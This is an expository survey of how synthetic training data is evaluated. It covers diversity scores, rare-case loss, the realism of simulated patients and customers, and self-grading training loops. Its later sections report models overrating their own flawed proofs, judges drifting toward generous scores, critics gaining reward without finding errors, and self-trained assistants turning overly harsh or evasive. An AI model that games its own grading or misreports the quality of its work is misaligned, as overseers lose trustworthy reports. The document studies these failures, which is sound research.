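Suppose a dataset has four examples in two pairs, where the examples within a pair are identical and the pairs have nothing in common. The rows of the similarity matrix K are then (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The eigenvalues of K/4 are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, because each pair contributes one eigenvalue equal to its share of the data. Their entropy is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2, so the Vendi score is e^(ln 2) = 2. Four identical examples would score 1, and four with nothing in common would score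 4.

| Dataset | Chance that two random examples differ | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs | 0.50 | 2 |
| Ten equal groups | 0.90 | 10 |
| A hundred equal groups | 0.99 | 100 |
| Nine groups of 11% and one of 1% | 0.891 | 9.3 |
| The same data after the 1% group disappears | 0.889 | 9.0 |

The last two rows show that the Vendi score is also poor at detecting the loss of rare cases, since losing a whole group lowers it by only 3%. It doesn't measure quality either, and Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure that does. One solution is to calculate variety only over examples that passed the audit for correctness.

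In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. In each series of five sets, they changed one thing: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across them, or how far apart the topics were. They checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. Graph entropy, which links the points into a network and measures its structure, had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, and the Vendi score had 0.77. Average distance did much worse, and Su and colleagues advise against it.

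The results also depended on the embedding model. Average distance worked reasonably well for two of the three tasks with a different model, while an embedding built to represent writing style could not detect variety in topics. A model that measures the variety of its own output has the same limitation. If it confuses two diseases and describes both the same way, it may still count them as two subjects because their names differ.

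### What repeated attempts reveal

For questions with checkable answers, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a question is right with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, averaged over all questions. If c of n recorded attempts are right, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

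One model might have a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on any try, while another always answers 60% of the questions correctly and never the other 40%. The second is more accurate on a single try, but with ten tries per question, the first gets at least one right answer on 99.9% of questions and the second stays at 60%. A developer who looked only at single-try accuracy would call the change from the first model to the second an improvement, even though the model no longer produces any right answers for a judge to select on 40% of questions. Song and colleagues observed this kind of decline in many-try accuracy while single-try accuracy rose over several rounds.

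Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, can reward guessing and miss a lack of variety. On multiple-choice questions with five options, random guessing reaches 99% in 20 attempts. A model that always gives the same correct solution to each problem scores 100%, so pass@k reflects variety only on problems the model doesn't solve reliably.

### Have the rare cases survived?

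The most direct test for rare cases is to sort the examples into categories and compare the counts with an outside list, such as a hospital's diagnoses. The list should not come from the model, which can't name a disease it has never learned. The test also needs many examples. If a disease correctly makes up one example in a thousand, 67% of random samples of 400 will still not include it. It takes about 3,000 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

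Counting the examples in each category can miss losses within a category. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator for six rounds on pictures of T-shirts and bags, and added noise to the synthetic images. By count, bags still made up more than a fifth of the output, close to their original 20%. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share, and T-shirts distorted by the noise made up the difference.

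The paper's main contribution is a way to forecast such losses without running every loop to the end. Each round of a loop trains a model on 128 examples, some real and the rest generated by the previous model. The researchers train many models for a single round on sets with different numbers of rare examples, and record how often each model generates rare examples. From those rates they calculate the probability that a training set with, say, six rare examples leads to one with five, two or none. They repeat the calculation for six rounds to get the chance that typical rare examples will fall below half their proper share.

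On simple two-dimensional data, these forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten kinds of generator. For the tenth, the error was 16 points because the generator's behaviour kept changing from round to round. The method can't work from one round alone because it needs a few short pilot loops to supply realistic training sets. The tests covered only two-dimensional points and small images of clothing, so the method's accuracy on text is unknown.

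### Do all models give the same answers?

Using several models may add little variety, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions to 25 models, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, where 1 means identical. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and question. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

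For comparison, answers to unrelated questions had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question will be much more similar than that. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all same-question pairs in the original study. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

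Counting ideas directly also shows that models' answers cluster heavily around a few ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. Asking the models to write as a poet with startling imagery more than tripled one embedding measure of variety, from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The count of ideas is uncertain because the language model that labelled the answers couldn't classify many of the reworded ones. Still, the embedding measure rose far more than the number of ideas, which is a good reason not to treat embedding spread as a count of ideas.

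Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same questions would be. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) offers a partial comparison from another set of tasks, in which human answers scored 0.971 for variety of meaning and synthetic ones 0.951. The synthetic scores differed little between models, so adding a second model may increase variety less than a developer expects.

### Is the human data really human?

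Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from paid online workers, but suspected that models had written most of them. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) propose screening a collection for machine-written text before training. Their score combines the variety of the collection's vocabulary, the frequency of its rarer phrases, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The score then measures how far the collection is from a sample of text known to be human.

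Ordinary repetitive writing can trigger false alarms. A threshold meant to flag 5% of clean collections flagged 21% of the clinical, legal and encyclopedic ones. Setting the threshold on a separate clean sample reduced this to about 4% for all three. But the "clean" text in those fields came from templates rather than real records, and all the tests were tiny. On deliberately repetitive fake text, vocabulary alone tracked the amount of contamination better than the combined score did. When Myakala and colleagues removed the most suspicious 75% of one collection, they also deleted genuine facts. The score also doesn't measure whether a text is correct, since people write errors and models write many accurate sentences.

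### Do the scores predict training results?

The clearest evidence that variety matters comes from *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4.1 write variants of GSM8K problems and GPT-5 solve them. Across seven datasets, they based the variants on between 0.1% and 10% of the original problems, with fewer variants of each problem as that share rose. They then scored each dataset against a broad reference set. Fidelity measures how close each generated example is to its nearest reference example. Diversity measures how much further the examples would have to move to cover the whole reference set in the right proportions.

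A model with a billion parameters was more accurate after training on datasets with higher diversity scores, with a correlation of 0.97. Fidelity had no reliable relation to accuracy. The correlation comes from only seven datasets that differed mainly in one setting, so it probably overstates how well the diversity score would predict results across unrelated datasets. The experiment also didn't vary how many solutions were wrong, so it can't show how much correctness a developer should give up for variety.

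Measuring both quality and variety gives only a rough indication of how useful generated data will be for training. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make it write text with traits such as flattery, then trained detectors on that text. Across 112 configurations, those that produced the trait most reliably tended to yield worse detectors. Adding a measure of variety to the usual quality score made it predict detector performance more consistently, but the correlation never exceeded 0.49, so the score explained at most about a quarter of the variation in performance. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), which used a similar method for languages with little training text, also cautions that more varied data doesn't always produce a better model.

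## Do simulated patients and users behave like real people?

If a simulated patient or user doesn't behave like a real person, the answering model is trained on conversations unlike those it will have in practice. An audit could miss this even if it found every reply in a simulated consultation correct. Self-play in Go doesn't have this problem, because a program that plays against itself faces a genuine Go player.

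### How to build a simulated patient

Most simulated patients and users are ordinary chat models given a long prompt. The prompt usually contains a case description (the facts), a persona (how the person talks and behaves) and rules, such as answering truthfully from the case and ending the conversation once the problem is solved.

In *MentalArena*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2024) had one model play both therapist and patient. They paired each of 106 descriptions of patients' beliefs and coping habits, written by clinical psychologists, with a behaviour pattern from a library compiled by mental health experts. After some conversation, the therapist wrote down its understanding of the patient, and a program compared this with the hidden description. If they differed too much, GPT-4 told the therapist what it had missed, and the conversation continued. The therapist then proposed several diagnoses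 and treatments. The simulated patient picked the best diagnosis and acted out how its health would change under each treatment. The researchers then trained the model on that diagnosis and the treatment that worked best in the simulation.

The simulated patient in this design is also the judge, so it decides things that a real patient couldn't. A person with depression can't tell which of several diagnoses is right or predict how a drug will affect them. If the model wrongly predicts that a drug works, its simulated patient will recover on that drug, and the mistake will enter the training data as a success. Training raised GPT-3.5's average score on eight sets of written questions from 45.7% to 63.4%, but such questions don't test whether the simulated patients resembled real ones.

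Simulated patients and users tend to be articulate and cooperative because developers train chat models to write clear, complete and polite replies, and the models still write this way when they play these roles. The case description adds to the problem by giving the model a list of the facts that matter, while a real patient has many sensations and worries and may not know which ones the doctor needs to hear about. Misunderstandings are probably also rarer when the same model plays both sides, since both will interpret a vague phrase such as "a funny turn" in the same way.

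### What changes when real people take part

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) made a direct medical comparison in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they liked. Participants read scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors, then named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

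| Who worked through the scenario | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full text | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at naming conditions or choosing an action. They often left out details the model needed, and sometimes the model mentioned the right condition but the person didn't put it in their answer. The simulated users reproduced only a little over half of the drop in naming conditions, and none of the drop in choosing an action. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also not ill. Real patients know their symptoms better than someone who has read a paragraph about them, but they may be frightened or in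 pain.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in customer service, reported in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a common test in which an assistant with access to a company's database handles requests such as returning an order or changing a flight, while another model plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and 77.8% of the time with the easiest of them.

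The transcripts help to explain the difference. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when asked, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, confirmed every detail and finished in three turns. Simulated customers also judged the assistant too generously. On a three-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's resemblance to a human more than one point higher than people did.

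The true gap may be larger, because the researchers used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which people had played their part badly, and this may have removed some of the confusion that a real service would encounter. But a simulator's own mistakes can also make an assistant fail. Four models that other teams had trained to imitate people produced success rates below the rate with real people, apparently because these simulators couldn't follow the task. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A realistic success rate therefore doesn't show that the simulated customers are realistic.

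Simulators also represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 shopping tasks. The assistant succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who spoke standard American English and in 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated results differed from the real ones by 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, averaged over levels of difficulty.

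Simulated users made the hardest tasks look too hard. The assistant never succeeded on these tasks with simulated users, but succeeded 30.8% of the time with real American users. Part of this difference is an artefact, because the researchers chose tasks that the assistant had failed in all five simulated runs, and it would probably have succeeded on some of them in a sixth.

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people, but only 40% of those in simulation. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see too few cases in which a customer misread a question or forgot half of the request.

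### Plausible one by one, too similar as a group

Developers of simulated patients more often ask clinicians whether the conversations seem realistic. *PATIENT-Ψ* (2024) combined GPT-4 with written models of patients' thinking, and both experts and trainees judged the result highly faithful to real patients. Trainees also felt practising with it had helped them, though the study didn't measure their skill. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians found 93.8% of the simulated patients' messages clinically realistic. Physicians gave similarly good ratings in *DischargeBench* (2026), where they objected most often to the patients' personalities.

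These ratings show that a real patient could have said such things, but not how often real patients say them. If fifty simulated patients all gave the same believable answer, each would still get a good rating.

*The Average Patient* (2026) tests for this problem with questionnaires that real people have also completed. One of them, the PHQ-9, measures how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". One person with a total of 18 might score 3 on six symptoms and 0 on the others, while another scores 2 on all nine. The study had 17 models answer as patients with a stated severity, then compared their answers with those of real respondents who had the same total.

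Across several questionnaires, simulated patients' answers varied less than real people's, by a factor of 1.5 to 11. Among those with high PHQ-9 totals, at least 99% of simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47–62% of real respondents. The models also exaggerated when they played someone with mild depression. Their median total was 12, although the mild range ends at 9.

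People who are pretending make the first mistake less than the models do. In an earlier study of trauma symptoms, researchers asked 39 healthy students to fake an injury for money. These students answered "not at all" 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. The models' ratio was never above 0.37. This comparison rests on one small group of fakers, but the difference is large.

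The paper explains the lack of variety with a bound on entropy (H), measured here in bits. For a questionnaire with answers numbered k,

H(all answers) ≤ H(persona) + Σ H(answer k, given the persona)

Simulated patients can differ only because their personas differ or because the model answers the same persona in different ways. A persona that names one of four severities contributes at most two bits of information, and the models' answers to a given severity were very predictable. Longer personas allow more variation, but the models don't produce all of it. Given a published set of 400 detailed client descriptions, the models produced different patterns of answers for only 43–68% of the clients, compared with 97–98% for 400 real people.

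Unrealistic simulated patients can make a bad diagnostic system look good. When the patients were given only a severity level, they had almost every symptom, so a system that carefully asked about each one scored no better than a system that assumed they were all present. When the patients were given real symptom profiles, the system that asked got 96–98% of symptoms right, compared with 81% for the system that assumed.

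### What medical schools learned from actors

Medical schools have long used actors, known as standardised patients, to train and examine students. Clinicians write the case, and trainers rehearse the actors and check recordings against the script. In a stricter test, doctors agree that an actor may visit their practice but don't know who or when, and researchers ask them afterwards whether they spotted the actor.

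*Contextual Errors and Failures in Individualizing Patient Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2010) used actors who visited doctors as patients. In some visits the actor hinted at a problem in the patient's life, such as losing a job and being unable to afford a medicine. Doctors made an error-free plan in 73% of straightforward visits, but in only 22% of those where the plan depended on following up such a hint. A simulated patient who volunteers everything at the start would not test whether a doctor follows up on hints.

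Actors are limited by their scripts, as simulated patients and users are. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) judges simulated patients against actors' dialogue because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain, but acknowledges that this standard is imperfect. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) note that actors don't fully capture real patients' anxiety, varied ways of speaking and unpredictable illnesses.

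An actor who plays a patient in a medical exam is a different person from the doctor and has been a patient at some point, whereas a simulated patient may be a copy of the model that is treating it. Exams also use the same patient for every student so that the marks are comparable, but training data that is this uniform leaves out most kinds of patient.

Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2006) reviewed studies that compared doctors' self-assessments with outside measures of their competence. Of 20 comparisons, 13 showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one, and seven showed a positive one. In several studies, the least skilled and the most confident doctors judged themselves least accurately. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a model's rating of a consultation in which it played the doctor, but it doesn't predict how accurate that rating will be. The doctors were judging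 their general ability, while a model usually scores one answer at a time, and a developer can check those scores against thousands of cases with known diagnoses.

### Can a better prompt fix the problem?

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to act more like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, up from 7%, while people did so in 6%. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

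Seshadri and colleagues also got mixed results. Asking simulated users to be less polite brought the results closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants, but further from those of Nigerians and speakers of standard American English. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and city increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points.

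Giving a model real data works better than telling it how to act. When *The Average Patient* gave models real people's questionnaire answers to put into words, the simulated interviews recovered half to two thirds of the variety in those answers. Profiles generated by a statistical model fitted to the survey worked about as well, which could help where privacy rules prevent the use of individual records.

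### Does an unrealistic partner spoil the training data?

Most of these studies test a finished assistant with different partners, so they measure errors in evaluation, which don't always become errors in training. If an easy customer helps every reply equally, the developer's success rate will be too high but the ranking of the replies will stay the same, just as it would if a judge added a point to every answer. Training suffers when the partner changes which reply is better. For example, if simulated customers always volunteer their order number, an assistant that never asks for it does as well as one that asks.

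Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested the effect on training directly. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. Some simulated users were a model playing a role, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots. They compared each trained assistant with the original on WildBench, a set of real requests for which other models grade the replies. They also ran a study of two of the assistants in which 283 people chose between replies while working on a piece of writing.

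| Simulated user in training | Wins against the original, WildBench | Wins against the original, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a stated goal | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play with a real opening message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-play with a persona | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the simplest role-player raised the judges' score for the assistant from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that role-player, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. The choice of role-player mattered most in creative writing and made no clear difference in mathematics or programming, where success depends less on the conversation.

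This experiment is strong evidence that the simulated user can spoil training even when the judge stays the same. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the fine-tuned user was more varied and more difficult as well as more realistic, and the experiment doesn't separate these properties. The people in the study did only writing tasks, and the assistant models were small.

Real transcripts also have to come from conversations like the ones being simulated. UserLM-8B, one of the specialised simulators in the customer-service comparison, was trained on the same general collection of chatbot conversations that Suh and colleagues used. It resembled people less than most ordinary chat models did, perhaps because that collection contains few customer-service requests.

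There is less support for making simulated users deliberately vague. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, made simulated customers less informative by deleting each sentence of their replies with a fixed probability. When each sentence had a 40% chance of deletion, an assistant trained with complete replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2% success on one test. An assistant trained with the deletions scored 39.2%, so practice with incomplete replies hadn't helped. Telling the assistant that replies might be incomplete didn't help either, although it then asked for missing details five times as often.

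Simulated customers who left out information became useful only when Bao and colleagues changed the training method. The new method made the assistant write down what it still needed to know, and rewarded individual turns instead of giving the whole conversation one score. On a set of booking tasks, this raised a small model's success rate with these customers from 72.0% to 76.8%. All of these tests used simulated customers, though, and real people leave out what they think is obvious or find embarrassing rather than omitting sentences at random.

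Using a different model as the partner might prevent private misunderstandings between two copies of the same model, but there is little evidence that it does. Suh and colleagues found no significant gain from replacing their role-player with newer and larger models, although a larger fine-tuned user model did produce a better assistant. All 17 models in *The Average Patient* produced patients who were too similar, so a partner from another company would probably have the same fault. Neither study compared a copy of the same model with an equally capable different model.

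Developers also need a way to recognise bad simulated users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or stopping too early. Three existing sets of checks caught only five or six of them. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults. The existing checks' combined scores even rated users who had been told to approve broken work above normal ones. Missing these users is especially risky when they supply the training signal, because the assistant then learns that broken work is good enough.

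## Training experiments in which a model grades its own free-form answers

Where no program can check a model's replies, developers often have the model itself, or a copy of it, decide which ones it should learn from. They have run such training experiments since 2022 and report a better model in nearly all of them. How far these reports can be trusted depends on what information came from outside the model and who graded the finished system.

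### Written principles in place of human labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They began with an assistant that had been trained on human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. It answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised its reply against one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, and rewrote it, repeating this step until it had made four rewrites per prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised replies, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

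In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt, and another language model picked the less harmful one under a randomly chosen principle. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these choices and 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness, then trained the fine-tuned model to score well on it. People supplied the principles, the helpfulness labels and 42,496 of the harmful prompts used in the first stage, while models supplied the other 140,335 prompts and every label for harm.

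Crowdworkers then talked with pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels. This is stronger evidence than most later work offers, since humans did the judging. But the comparison was biased towards the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer replies that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

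The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even from the largest model, and asking that model for a rewrite with no critique worked almost as well. The rewrites still helped, probably because a harmful reply, such as instructions for hacking a neighbour, is easier to recognise than a false one, which may require looking up facts. With too much training on the reward, the assistant could become overly harsh, or add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

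### A model that scores its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model without a separate reward model. They first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. Training then continued in rounds of five steps each.

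1. A fixed chat model wrote new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored every answer out of five, adding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal.
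5. The model trained on the pairs by direct preference optimization, starting from its latest weights.

The first of the paper's three iterations is fine-tuning on human data. Only the later two used the model's own judgments, one with 3,964 pairs and the other with 6,942.

| Measure | After human data only | After one self-graded round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
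| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science exam questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

GPT-4 judged the model to be twice as good as before, but the model's scores on these three tests with answer keys fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues point out that the training prompts had little to do with these tests and that training on human feedback has caused similar losses, so the fall doesn't prove that the judge rewarded false statements. Still, there is no sign that the model learned any facts or mathematics from grading itself. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-rewarding methods had done poorly in mathematics, and proposes grading individual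 steps instead.

Most of the improvement in judging also came from human data. Agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% to 78.7% when the researchers added the grading examples, and the two self-graded rounds added only three more percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments by themselves comparing answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They too saw a growing advantage over the baseline. This supports the method, but 50 prompts is a small sample, and people can also mistake a longer answer for a better one.

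### Training the judge as well

A judge that stays the same while the answers improve will eventually give almost every answer full marks. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge as well as to answer. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer 11 times. For the answer whose grades varied most, the model then acted as a meta-judge, comparing pairs of its written verdicts and picking the more accurate one. The best and worst verdicts formed a preference pair for training the judge. As in the earlier method, the model learned to grade from human-ranked answers before the first round, and no human labels were used after that.

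The experiment ran for four rounds and trained the judge in the first two. GPT-4 compared the results with those of a reference model on two sets of prompts.

| Test and training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, answers only | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, answers and judging | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
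| Arena-Hard, answers only | 24.2% | 23.2% | 26.3% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| Arena-Hard, answers and judging | 24.2% | 25.1% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 29.1% |

The gains had almost stopped by the fourth round without judge training, but continued on AlpacaEval 2 with it. The advantage on Arena-Hard could be chance, because those scores have a margin of error of about two points. Song and colleagues found that the benefit of self-judging on school mathematics disappeared within two or three rounds. Gains from self-grading therefore seem to last a handful of rounds, although few experiments have run longer.

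It isn't clear that the judge became more accurate. On 170 pairs of answers, its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.0% before this training to 57.4% after the fourth round, but the margin of error was more than seven points. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last.

The meta-judge also became biased toward high scores. It preferred the verdict with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second, which trained the judge to grade more generously. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The error grew because the model that made it also supplied the training signal. Grades clustered near the maximum also make it harder to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

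Answer length was also a problem, which the researchers countered by choosing the shortest of the top-scoring answers and rejecting the longest of the low-scoring ones. In a separate comparison, they trained the fourth round of the answers-only model with different amounts of this correction. With none, its plain win rate rose from 34.6% to 36.1%, but its length-adjusted win rate slipped from 34.9% to 34.7%. With a strong correction, the plain rate fell to 32.0% and the adjusted rate rose to 35.8%. The differences are small, but whether the model appeared to improve depended on whether the evaluator adjusted for length.

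### Tying the critic to known answers

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not a written critique of a solution. Several methods use the problem's known answer to assess critiques indirectly.

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SCRIT. Seven other models wrote solutions to problems with known answers. The critic, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, studied a reference solution that had reached the right answer, then criticised a different solution step by step and wrote a corrected version. Without the reference, it tended to approve wrong solutions. The critic then reviewed its own correction without the reference, and the researchers kept the critique only if the critic judged the correction to be right.

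That filter kept 92% of the critiques on GSM8K problems but only 27% of those on olympiad problems, so the training data leaned towards easy problems. After training, the model corrected 50.0% of deliberately chosen wrong solutions, up from 39.7%. When it reviewed its own solutions, as it would in a self-grading loop, the share that was right after review rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%.

Accuracy improved more when the data-generating step included reference solutions. Across all the solutions in the test, accuracy after criticism rose from 53.0% to 58.3% with references and to about 55.1% without them. The model did not see references during the test. Accuracy kept rising over three rounds, but each round used the same outside answers.

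Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, reward a critique according to the corrections it leads to. A 7-billion-parameter model solves a problem, writes several critiques of its solution, and then writes several corrections after each critique. The critique's reward is the share of its corrections that match the known answer, so six matches out of eight give 0.75. Handwritten rules subtract a full point if the critique contains invented content. Averaging over corrections helps because a model can make a mistake even after a good critique.

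The critic in this method always works on the model's current solutions. Bao and colleagues found that critics trained on solutions from earlier rounds had trouble with newer ones. Their third-round Qwen critic scored 32.5% on second-round solutions but 24.8% on solutions from its own round. The third-round mistakes may have been harder to find, but a self-grading loop needs a critic that can handle them either way. With this method, the Qwen model averaged 78.4% on four mathematics tests, against 74.8% for the best competing method. The model generated its own solutions, critiques and corrections during reinforcement learning, but the answers came from outside, and it initially learned from critiques written by a 72-billion-parameter model.

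A critic rewarded only when an answer is later corrected can earn that reward by prompting another attempt, without finding the mistake. *Critique-RL* (Xi et al., 2026) therefore first trains the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, using a rule-based reward, and only then rewards it for improved answers. The paper reports a 9.0% gain for a Qwen2.5 model on the kinds of task used in training and 5.7% on other kinds.

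Essays have no answer key. Moonshot AI's technical report on its Kimi K2 model (2025) describes how the model acts as its own critic, comparing its answers to open-ended prompts against written rubrics. The developers keep updating the critic with results from tasks that a program can check, hoping that more accurate judgment on those tasks will carry over to essays. These results regularly give the critic outside information, but they don't show what makes a good essay. The developers also acknowledge that the rubrics may favour confident answers to ambiguous questions.

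Newer methods separate out what a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides a rubric into criteria that a program can match, such as the correct time or option letter, and criteria that require understanding language. *SkillCoach* (2026) lets a rubric change during training, but accepts a new version only if the score from program-checked results does not fall and the evidence for its other scores improves. These rules stop a rubric from drifting into conflict with the tests, but they don't help with qualities that the tests don't measure.

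*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards for a critic on tasks where tests can't verify the answer. The first scores the critique alone, and the second scores the change in the answer without showing the critique. The third scores whether the critique identified a real weakness and the revision fixed it, so a critique gets no credit for a second attempt that improved by luck. But all three scores come from judge prompts, so a blind spot in the judge would affect them all.

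### A verifier for proofs, and a check on the verifier

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, which often have no final answer to check. Experts graded a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatal flaws, and the verifier learned to predict those grades. But it could give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the fault, so experts also graded its explanations, and a meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. The verifier then earned full reward only if its grade was right and the faults it named were real.

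A proof writer trained against this verifier had to assess its own work too. Apart from a check on format, its reward was

0.76 × (proof's grade) + 0.24 × (quality of its self-assessment)

Shao and colleagues added a self-assessment because the proof-writing model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. The model receives the full point only for a correct proof with an accurate self-assessment. If it submits a worthless proof, it receives 0 for rating the proof as perfect but can receive 0.24 for explaining what is wrong.

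As the proofs improved, expert grading became slow, so an automatic procedure replaced it for the last two rounds. The verifier checked each proof many times, and votes by the meta-verifier determined which of the reported faults were confirmed. A proof got the lower grade if enough checks agreed on a confirmed fault, and it counted as correct if no check produced one.

Repeated reading works very well against random oversights. If each reading independently misses a flaw 90% of the time, the chance that 64 readings all miss it is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. But if the model can't recognize that kind of flaw, all 64 readings miss it, and the faulty proof enters training labeled as perfect. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment. This supports the labels' average accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that they catch rare kinds of flaw.

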